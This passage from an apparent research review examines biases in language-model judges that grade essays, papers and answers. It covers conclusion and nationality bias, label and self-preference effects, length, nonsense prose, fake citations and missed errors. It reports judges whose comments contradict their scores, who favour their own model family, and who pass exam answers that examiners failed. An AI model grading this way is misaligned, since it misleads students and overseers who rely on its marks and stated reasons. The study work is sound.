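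These are extreme cases, and the average gaps were smaller. For harmful claims, the denial outscored the claim by 0.78 points (Qwen3 4B) to 2.56 points (Aya Expanse 8B) under one standard prompt. Most of the judges were small, but DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, had a gap of 2.51 points, so small size does not explain the effect. The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the bias on harmful or false claims, and the instruction to set agreement aside made it worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

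The researchers also examined the judges' written reasoning in cases where a bare assertion had scored 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the judge wrote that the statement had no support but still gave it a high score. For example, one judge gave a 6 to "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act" because it was a "generally accepted truth", while noting that it lacked evidence. In another 11%, the judge cited a vague scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited specific studies or institutions that the statement never mentioned. A teacher therefore can't check a mark just by reading the comments, since the judge may note a weakness without lowering the mark for it.

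The bias also appeared when seven models rated the quality of essays and judged debates. The essays were well written and had the same structure, but reached different conclusions. In the debates, both speakers used the same speech structure, and the researchers swapped their positions to rule out an effect of order. These are the results on harmful stereotypes for four of the judges:

| Judge | Points lost by a good essay with a harmful conclusion | Points gained by the true side of a debate |
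|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Gemma and Llama are both small open-weight models from 2024, yet Gemma's penalty on essays was 14 times Llama's. Asking for reasons also made a large difference when OLMo judged debates, raising the true side's advantage from 0.36 points to 2.86, and judges' explanations often cited factual accuracy. All four models are small and three date from 2024, so the table is a poor guide to the size of the bias in current frontier models.

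### Where in training the bias grows

Zahraei and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in Tulu 3, an open model with versions available from several stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked better. A final stage rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

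| Stage | Gap on harmful claims | Gap on misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| After DPO | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| After checkable rewards | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Most of the gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning. It may have existed even earlier, since the comparison does not include the model before fine-tuning. DPO then widened the gap, by 35% for misinformation, which is why the researchers call it the critical stage.

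They also blame the training data rather than the DPO method, because the bias survives all three stages. This doesn't follow, because each stage changed both the data and the method, and rewarding a model for correct mathematics would do little to remove a bias in how it judges essays. Training two copies of a model on the same preference data with different methods would be a better test.

### When a false conclusion should cost marks

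Marking an essay down for a false conclusion is sometimes justified. An argument with true premises and valid reasoning cannot have a false conclusion, so an essay that concludes that bleach cures COVID-19 must contain an error, even if the marker cannot find it. A biology teacher should deduct marks for that. But in a debating class where the teacher assigns the sides, the same deduction would punish students for the side they were given.

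But a true conclusion doesn't make an argument sound, and a bare assertion isn't an argument. Concern for truth can therefore justify the score of 1 for "bleach can cure COVID-19", but not the 6 for "bleach cannot cure COVID-19". It also doesn't justify the high scores that judges gave after noticing that evidence was missing.

An evaluator told to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement should not rate an argument as more persuasive because it agrees with the conclusion, even though persuasiveness can fairly be taken to depend on what the audience already believes. The essay results are more ambiguous, because "quality" can reasonably include soundness. They show that the conclusion affects the score, but whether it has too much weight depends on the rubric.

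To show that a model's beliefs drive its scores, Zahraei and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on documents about an invented person, Soriel Anvik. After training on 1,002 admiring documents, the model's score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, roughly 1 to 1.7 points.

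The researchers argue that the model cannot have been tracking the truth, because there is no truth about Anvik. The experiment shows that changing a model's beliefs changes its scores, but the model could still have been trying to reward truth. Any judge that rewards truth has to rely on its own beliefs, and reading a thousand documents that praise Anvik gives a model some reason to treat Anvik as honest.

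Some of their other examples are harder to explain as concern for truth. Gemma 2 9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1. Its stated reason was that the second sentence "perpetuates racism". The two sentences are equally defensible, so the judge was probably reacting to the words' associations.

Rent control is different because an essay on either side can be reasonable. *LLM-REVal* comes a little closer to this case, with research papers whose conclusions are unwelcome but not false. It paired papers that expose weaknesses in AI models with papers that propose new methods and had the same score from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the papers about weaknesses 0.475 points lower on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.313 lower. Matching on human scores makes it less likely that those papers were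 simply worse. But the models may have favoured new methods over diagnosis, which is as much a preference about the type of contribution as about the conclusion.

### An author's nationality

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) kept the text the same and changed only its supposed author. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) wrote 4,800 one-paragraph statements on 24 topics, including vaccine mandates and the sovereignty of Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One of the ten prompts gave no source. The other nine attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

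When the prompt gave no source, the judges' agreement with the statements averaged above 90% across the whole dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* mistakenly presents this figure as agreement among the models.

All four judges agreed less with a statement when told that its author was "a person from China". DeepSeek's agreement dropped the most on average, by 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement dropped by 24.4 points, Grok's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6.

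Changing the stated author could reduce an individual rating from high to zero. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as being from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a statement supporting publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the proposal did not fit the American system.

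Germani and Spitale conclude that the judges compared each statement with the view expected of someone of the author's nationality. This explains the results better than a general hostility to Chinese people would, since DeepSeek, for example, agreed slightly more with statements on the war in Gaza when the author was Chinese.

This study measured agreement rather than grades, and a fair examiner can give high marks to an essay they disagree with. But Zahraei and colleagues found that models often fail to separate agreement from quality. If current judges share both weaknesses, a Chinese student who defended Taiwanese independence could lose marks when the judge was told the student's nationality. Grading the same essays with different stated nationalities would test this directly.

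### Human and AI labels

Telling the judges that a language model had written a statement, rather than giving no source, made little difference in the Zurich study. Average agreement fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points for three judges and rose by 0.6 for o3-mini.

The effect was much larger in a study of literary style that made judges choose between two texts. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose the version that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that presented GPT-4's text as human and the human text as AI. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version:

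| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. These figures count the label's effect twice, because the reversal takes an advantage from one text and gives it to the other. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate the effect of a single label. Let *a* be the quality of GPT-4's version, *b* the quality of the human version and *h* the advantage of a human label over an AI one. The log-odds of choosing GPT-4's version are a − b − h with correct labels and a − b + h with reversed ones. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 2h, so for the models

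$$h = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.641}{0.359} - \ln\frac{0.298}{0.702}\right) \approx 0.72.$$

If two texts were equally good, the one labeled as human-written would win about 67% of the time. For human judges, h is about 0.28 and the win rate is 57%. These estimates are rough because they pool judges with different tastes.

The labels in the main experiment also named Queneau, whose fame might have influenced the judges, but the models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and reversing the labels changed their choices by 25.8 points.

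A label can be reasonable evidence when a reader is unsure. Someone who knows little about Cockney might sensibly trust a published translator over GPT-4. There is less reason to rely on the label for the lipogram, a text that must not contain the letter *e*, because a reader can check it directly. GPT-4's version contained nine *e*s, yet models chose it in 11 of 38 cases when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was mislabelled, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 with correct labels.

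The models' reasons changed along with their choices. They praised the translator's phonetic spelling of Cockney when the labels were correct, but one called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were reversed. In the second experiment, reversing the labels changed the chosen text in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of judgements. When a judge discussed, under both sets of labels, how well the texts followed the rules of the style, its argument switched to favour the other text in 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity.

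Labels may have mattered so much more in the Queneau experiment than in the Zurich study because of the difference in format. The Queneau judges had to choose between texts they found about equally good, whereas the Zurich judges rated one statement at a time and already agreed with most of the statements. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove that the format was responsible.

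*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that models give higher scores to texts labeled with human names than to texts labeled with model names. The effect of a label depended heavily on the document. For example, Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model.

### Papers and essays that models wrote

For most essays, the judge isn't told who wrote them, so any preference for AI-written work has to come from the text itself. *LLM-REVal* compared 100 real submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, with papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. Papers with an average score of at least 6 counted as accepted.

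| Reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The AI papers contained no real experiments. To save money, the researchers had the writing system predict its results and capped each improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. The reviewers had no way of knowing this, but the papers they preferred had less scientific value than they appeared to.

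The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the models had most strongly favoured the AI paper and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science, without naming the authors. Two people judged each pair. Of the 30 judgements, 17 (56.7%) favoured the human paper, 10 (33.3%) favoured the AI paper and 3 were ties. This is too few to show that people prefer human papers. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also tends to select cases where chance inflated the AI paper's score. Still, people did not share the models' preference in the pairs where it was strongest.

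AI-written school essays can score even better. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) studied trial exams in Estonia, where two people had marked each student's essay. They had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the final-year exam, then grade them in a separate call for each of the rubric's nine criteria. Nineteen essays got the full 27 points and the other got 26. GPT-4.1 gave 764 student essays an average of 18.2, while the human markers gave them an average of 13.95. One human marker awarded full marks seven times and the other twice, never to the same essay.

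Favouritism is only one possible explanation for GPT-4.1 giving its own essays full marks. It had received guidance based on the rubric before writing, while students had to apply the public rubric from memory under time pressure, and some did not take the trial seriously. GPT-4.1 was also lenient towards everyone, scoring students about 4.3 points higher than human markers did. Subtracting the same amount from its own essays' scores would leave them at 22.7, still far above the student average. No human marked the AI essays, so it is unknown how much of this advantage they deserved.

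Other evidence suggests that AI essays deserve good marks under many rubrics. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), trained raters for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, gave essays by language models average scores between 4 and 5 out of 6 without knowing the essays' source.

### A preference for AI or for fluent prose?

AI-written essays usually have correct spelling, standard grammar and a clear structure. A judge that rewards these qualities will favour AI essays even if it has no preference for AI writing as such. If half of all student essays had grammar and spelling errors and no AI essays did, the 0.6-point penalty that Jadhav and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B alone would put the AI essays 0.3 points ahead on average.

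This can happen without any affinity between models. ETS, which runs the GRE, has an older kind of grader called e-rater, which is not a language model and so cannot be recognising its own style. It scores essays from measurable features of their language. ETS reports that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did, and that the essays did well on language even when their ideas were limited.

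*LLM-REVal* provides similar evidence about current judges. When a model polished 40% of a human paper while keeping its results, the average score rose by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94. AI papers outscored human ones by a similar amount, 0.14 to 0.33 points. Wording could therefore account for much of the preference for AI papers, although polishing may also make an argument easier to follow, which a reviewer can fairly reward.

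Comparing the judge with people helps only if the people agree on what good writing is. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most measures, but a model that saw no author labels gave every AI story full marks for originality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred excerpts by human writers to excerpts that models wrote from a prompt, while 516 general readers preferred the AI excerpts for writing quality. A judge that favors AI prose could therefore look biased when compared with the trained readers but not when compared with the general readers. Both studies used literary writing, so they don't show how teachers would rate AI essays.

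A cleaner test would vary authorship and fluency separately. Editors could correct the language of student essays without changing the arguments, and add typical student errors to AI essays. If the corrected student essays scored as well as the original AI essays, the preference for AI essays would mainly be a preference for correct prose. If a gap remained, subject experts would have to check whether the AI essays had better arguments.

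Favouritism towards a judge's own model family is easier to isolate. *Same Text, Different Filename* had models from three companies judge one another's texts under a neutral label. It estimated how generous each judge was and how well each writer's texts usually scored, using only pairs in which judge and writer came from different families. Suppose a judge is half a point more generous than average and its own texts usually get a 7 from judges in other families. Its expected score for its own texts is 7.5, so an 8 would indicate half a point of self-preference. Judges favoured their own family's texts, except Claude Sonnet, which scored its own lower than expected. The method cannot detect a preference that all the models share, because texts that appeal to every judge look the same as texts that are better.

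## Do length, citations and literary polish earn marks without content?

Fluent prose is easier to follow, which may justify a judge's preference for it, but only if the prose means something. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4 on meaningless prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a news agency report from March 2026, describes the experiments.

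Heilig began with a scene of three short sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made it steadily stranger by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. The most extreme versions contained phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", which he considers almost total nonsense. The models consistently gave these versions higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on.

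One could defend the models' ratings, since Heilig asked about literary quality and some published poems are at least as hard to paraphrase as his phrases. The article gives no average scores or human ratings, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether human readers would have shown the same effect.

When Heilig added nonsense to an argument and asked the models to evaluate it, the rating sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A lower rating is reasonable, but nonsense should never raise one, because a meaningless sentence can't support a conclusion. An average could hide this problem. If nonsense added a point to half the arguments and took a point off the rest, the average change would be zero even though every rating had changed.

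Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was not involved in the research, agreed that such language can bypass a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different, arguing that all forms of intelligence have biases and blind spots. He still saw a danger where models work with little human supervision, for instance at journals that use them to review submissions. Peer-review experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that ornate wording would be a poor way to exploit such a journal. Complex vocabulary and syntax barely changed the ratings of research papers, while confident claims raised them.

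Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, but the phrases could also have reached it through training data. Either way, a newer model might grade the published phrases well and still overrate new ones, so each model version needs to be tested on new phrases.

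A judge's instructions can include rules against empty prose. A rubric for judging stories in *POLARIS* (2026) penalises language that sounds plausible but "does not actually mean anything when examined". It also penalises long runs of metaphor, even when each metaphor works. The first rule helps only if the judge can detect that a sentence is meaningless, and a judge that treats Heilig's phrases as deep may not apply it to them.

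### What a judge treats as good writing

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tried to identify the criteria DeepSeek R1 uses to judge prose and then tested whether its scores followed them. DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Moëll gave it 30 short texts at six levels, from novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf through news reports and blogs to anonymous forum posts, and it placed 24 of them at the intended level.

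Moëll inferred from the model's reasoning a standard of quality that puts deliberate choices above correctness. News reports, which the model judged clear and accurate, scored about 6 out of 10, while the literary passages scored 8 to 10. Difficult language did not explain the gap, since a standard readability formula placed the news reports at about a twelfth-grade level and the literary passages at about a seventh-grade level.

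To test the theory, Moëll weakened five famous passages in several ways and had the model score them again, repeating the experiment five times. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by only 0.41 points on average, while replacing the author's voice with a generic one lowered them by 2.3 and simplifying the structure by 2.8. All the changes together lowered scores by 5.6 points, which is less than the sum of the separate losses, perhaps because the changes overlap. Shortening Woolf's sentences, for example, also removes some of her voice. Using a generic voice lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points but George Orwell's by only 0.4.

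The small loss for vocabulary is surprising because the model had praised vocabulary in its reasoning. This is another reason not to assume that a judge's comments explain its score. The small loss also seems to conflict with Heilig's results, in which strange words helped. But Heilig's most extreme versions changed the sentences and atmosphere as well as the words, and they started from a scene with little else to admire. A passage by Woolf has other strengths that support its score when the vocabulary is made plainer.

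The fame of some texts may have raised their marks. The model named the author or work in six of its 30 explanations, all for texts in the top two levels. The four literary passages it recognised averaged 9.5, and the one it did not, by James Baldwin, got 8. Moëll also wrote imitations of the five literary authors. These averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals, but the imitations were probably also worse written, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

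Moëll argues that a model relying only on recognition would have kept giving the weakened passages high scores, but this holds only if the model still recognised them. It may recognise a passage with simpler words but not one in a generic voice, so lost recognition could produce the same pattern of small and large drops in score. Repeating the experiment with good unpublished prose would rule out this explanation.

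The study also works by removing qualities from passages, and a fair judge should give a lower score to a passage that has lost its voice. This doesn't show that the model would reward voice without content. The score of 6 for news may matter more for school essays. An essay that explains a policy clearly is more like a news report than a novel, and a judge asked only how "good" it is might hold it to a literary standard.

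### Separating length from content

As with jargon, a correlation between length and score can't show how much a judge values length itself, because longer essays often contain more. The correlation can also change direction when researchers group the texts differently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of short AI stories, the correlation between score and word count was −.34 overall but weakly positive within each of the two model families.

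To isolate the effect of length, researchers need at least three versions of an essay: the original, one with padding that only repeats or dilutes its content, and one that uses the same number of extra words to make a new argument. If a judge scores these 60, 62 and 68, length accounts for two of the eight points the third version gains over the original, and the new argument accounts for the other six.

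Padding that adds no content is hard to write, because a model asked to lengthen an essay will readily add an example or a qualification, and both are content. How a fair judge should score pure padding is also debatable. The score should fall if the rubric mentions concision and otherwise stay the same.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reviews research from 2023 and 2024 showing that model judges preferred longer chatbot answers, and more strongly than people did. Reward models, which score answers during training, also favored longer answers.

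The preference for longer answers now varies between model families. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which compares methods of reducing bias, includes 50 pairs of answers in which one is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Judges could choose either answer or call a tie, and a tie counted as correct. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

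| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

If there were no ties, Llama would have chosen the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times. Claude would have chosen the longer answer 22 times and the shorter one 28 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude's preference for brevity would be more convincing if it called most pairs ties. The evidence that some judges prefer longer answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that others prefer shorter ones.

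Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This shows that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o do not simply favour short answers, but it reveals little about Llama, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get every pair right.

Layout affected most of these judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%. People seem less susceptible to formatting than most of the models, although two annotators are too few to settle Shevlin's doubt.

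### Padding in direct scoring

Padding can also lower a score. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is about judges that check the advice of customer-support and network-management chatbots, but its tests used general questions and answers. GPT-4o wrote 11 altered versions of each of 50 good answers, adding a different feature that might sway a judge to each version. The judges, which scored the answers from 1 to 10, were three general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three smaller models that their developers had trained for judging.

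| Version of the answer | GPT-4o's average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.12 |
| Padded | 8.78 |
| With a factual error | 4.00 |
| With a wrong or irrelevant authoritative reference | 3.94 |

Most of the six judges scored padded answers slightly below the originals. Gao and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which emphasised correctness and relevance, but a minimal prompt that only asked for a score produced similar relative penalties.

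The method makes a reward for length hard to detect. The researchers chose the 50 questions from a set of 142 because GPT-4o gave their original answers the highest scores. Those answers averaged 9.12 out of 10, so padding could have raised the average by at most 0.88 points. A judge that rewarded length in mediocre answers might show no such preference here.

The way Gao and colleagues selected altered answers also makes the large penalty for bad references hard to interpret. They kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o scored it 9 or higher, and otherwise sent it back for improvement. Some answers pass such a filter through luck and score lower the next time, which could explain why the padded ones averaged 8.78. But the answers with bad references averaged 3.94, which is too low for luck to explain. Either they must have got through the filter some other way, or the final scoring must have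 differed from the filtering.

Gao and colleagues then looked at what happens when a model learns from such answers, a danger that Heilig also raised. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on either the original answers or high-scoring altered ones, and two judges scored what the copies wrote:

| Training answers | GPT-4o, originals | GPT-4o, altered | JudgeLM, originals | JudgeLM, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
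| 10 | 8.85 | 8.26 | 8.41 | 8.70 |
| 30 | 8.83 | 8.37 | 8.30 | 8.43 |
| 50 | 8.86 | 8.46 | 8.51 | 8.57 |

GPT-4o's scores support the researchers' conclusion that training on altered answers produces a worse model. JudgeLM, one of the judges trained specifically for grading, gave higher scores to the copies trained on altered answers in all three comparisons. Its score gaps are smaller and may be due to chance, but a developer who used only JudgeLM would have seen no sign of harm. When the researchers mixed the 50 answers with 1,000 ordinary training examples, even GPT-4o's scores hardly differed (8.74 with the original answers and 8.79 with the altered ones).

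### Citations and authority

A citation can be evidence that a claim is sound even if the reader never looks it up. Suppose 60% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones have citations. If a reader initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be sound or unsound, seeing a citation should raise the probability that it is sound to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If every writer can have a chatbot add plausible references, both shares approach 100%, and the presence of a citation no longer helps the reader distinguish sound claims from unsound ones. A language-model judge trained on older writing may still treat it as evidence.

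A 2024 experiment cited by Lukassen and colleagues supports Shevlin on this point, because fake references swayed both model judges and people. Model judges from 2026 may still be vulnerable. Yin and colleagues added fake citations, institutional names and jargon to wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose those answers, though the citations may not have been the cause. Hwang and colleagues also found that four older judges usually gave wrong mathematics solutions slightly higher scores when a sentence claimed that an expert had checked them.

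GPT-4o's score of 3.94 for answers with bad references suggests, by contrast, that bad references can lower marks. This may be partly because a wrong reference is itself an error, and GPT-4o deducted about as much for it as for factual errors. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the fake citations supported answers that were already wrong, so a judge that could not verify the facts might have treated the citations as evidence for the answer. The same judge could reward references it cannot assess and mark down those it can identify as irrelevant.

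### Putting the cue on either answer

Lukassen and colleagues designed their October 2026 study to detect whether judges favor or penalize padding and fake citations. They used CALM, a benchmark of judge biases in which each question has a better and a worse answer. CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding would choose the better answer and appear unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer, and did the same with fake citations to books, web pages and quotations.

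The study tested seven language models and eight decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Five of the language models date from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two are GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each model compared answers in 13,251 altered prompts, with instructions to ignore the length of the answers.

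A judge may also change its verdict by chance when it sees the same prompt twice. To allow for this, the researchers sent the original prompts twice and calculated

$$E = CR - RR,$$

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when nothing changes and RR is the share that stay the same after the alteration. If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts on identical prompts but only 90% after padding, the padding accounts for about seven verdicts in 100. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if they could be confident that the figure was above five.

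By this standard, each of the eight decision models was biased in three to eight of the 12 tests, and they were more biased than the 2026 language models. All eight changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which the 2026 language models hardly did. Several also favoured an answer when told that most people preferred it or that a famous model had written it. But the decision models cost 37 times less and gave more consistent verdicts when the researchers repeated a prompt, so a school that chose a judge for its price and consistency could end up with a more biased one.

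Emotional tone affected the decision models more than padding or citations did. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. In contrast, the overwrought language Heilig tested raised GPT's ratings. But Heilig asked for a judgment of literary quality, while Lukassen and colleagues asked for the better answer to mathematics and science questions, where a mournful tone is out of place.

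Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. In the questions used to test tone and padding, both answers were right and complete, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. A gloomy or padded rewrite could easily lose that advantage. Asking people to compare the rewritten answers would show how often the changed verdicts were justified.

### From short answers to essays

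None of these studies graded student essays, and length works differently in essays. An answer to a mathematics problem is complete once it gives the solution and the reasoning, so padding is easy to identify, whereas an essay can nearly always use another example or objection. Word limits also keep essays closer in length than the answers in these experiments. Expanding one of Kay and colleagues' 1,500-word bioscience essays by the factor Soumik used would produce 4,200 words, which few lecturers would accept.

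The nearest evidence from essays comes from OpRaise, whose models gave somewhat higher marks to longer psychology essays, although the human marks were almost unrelated to length. This fits a modest preference for length in models from 2026. It could also mean that the longer essays had strengths that the models rewarded more than the lecturers did. Only grading padded versions of the same essays could separate the two explanations.

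Short-answer tests could also underestimate how much a small preference affects essay grading. The decision models' probabilities showed that most alterations mainly changed low-confidence verdicts, and two essays from the same class are often close enough in quality to produce such a verdict.

Findings about citations are the hardest to extrapolate to essays because university rubrics often give marks for using sources, which makes a good reference part of the content. To test whether a judge rewards the sources themselves or just the presence of citations, researchers could write four versions of each essay that make the same claims but cite real sources that support them, real but irrelevant sources, invented sources, or no sources. A judge that only looked for references would score the first three alike, while a careful judge would score the first highest and give no credit for irrelevant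 or invented sources. A careful judge could spot many irrelevant sources from their titles but might need a search tool to identify invented ones, so researchers should run the test both with and without search.

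## Do evaluators notice errors of fact and reasoning in well-written work?

Suppose the student writing about rent control says that holding rents above the market level, instead of below it, causes a shortage of flats. The sentence is false, because higher rents leave flats empty, but the prose is no worse. Whether a judge lowers the grade for that one word is a separate question from whether it favors good prose, since a judge could catch every error or miss them all in either case.

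A judge may leave the grade unchanged because it lacks the relevant knowledge of economics or doesn't check the sentence against that knowledge. It may also detect the mistake, and perhaps even mention it in its comments, but deduct almost nothing.

### Varying accuracy and style separately

To separate the effects of errors and polish, researchers need four versions of each essay. Suppose a judge gives them these marks out of 10:

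| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 8 |
| With the error | 5 | 7.5 |

The error lowers the score by two marks in plain prose but by only half a mark in polished prose, so polish removes most of the penalty. The polished essay with the error also scores higher than the plain correct one, 7.5 to 7, and only this comparison shows style outweighing accuracy.

It doesn't show why. Let p be the marks that polish adds to a correct essay, e the marks that the error costs in plain prose, and h the part of that cost that disappears when the prose is polished. The polished essay with the error then beats the plain correct one by

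$$p - e + h,$$

which here is 1 − 2 + 1.5, or 0.5. A judge with p = 3, e = 2 and h = 0 would also prefer the polished essay with the error, by a full mark, although it deducts as much for the error in good prose as in bad. That judge overvalues style, but style does not blind it to the error. Yin and colleagues, who dressed up wrong answers and left the correct ones plain, tested only the diagonal, so their method could not tell these two judges apart.

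The size of the error matters too. A fair marker could prefer a fluent essay with one wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date, so human experts should also grade all four versions. Researchers should polish the essay first and then plant the error in both the original and the polished version, because a model that polishes a false sentence may correct it.

Some studies fill in part of the table. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote 50 genuine gossip articles in the style of serious news and asked models whether each version was fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake. Only nine verdicts changed, seven of them from right to wrong, so the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that a serious tone makes an article more believable. All the stories were true, so the bottom row of the table remains empty.

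*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures style and accuracy separately. In one test, a judge chooses between a true answer with a bullet point and the same answer without it. In another, it chooses between a true answer and an invented one. Neither test shows which answer the judge would choose if the invented one had the bullet point.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gives a judge two otherwise identical copies of the same reasoning. One includes an irrelevant but true sentence, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, and the other changes 365 to 100. Both sentences interrupt the reasoning equally, so any difference in the judge's verdicts comes from the falsehood. Essays would need a harder version of this test, in which the argument depends on the false sentence.

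### Legal judgments in a Polish exam

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, sit a written exam in which they draft a judgment on a given set of facts. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam, and the official examiners marked the three judgments. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the examiners' criteria and an answer key with 12 points.

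| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Examiners' mark for language (of 10) | GPT-4o's mark for language (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o would have passed them easily. The two differed most on the criterion for use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave each judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28.

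GPT-4o noticed at least one serious error but deducted little for it. Bielik, a small Polish model, relied on Article 107(3) of the procurement law, which concerns a ban on supplementing documents. According to the answer key, the public body should have asked the bidder for the missing documents under Article 107(2). The examiners concluded that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue. GPT-4o named both provisions correctly, called the mistake a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points.

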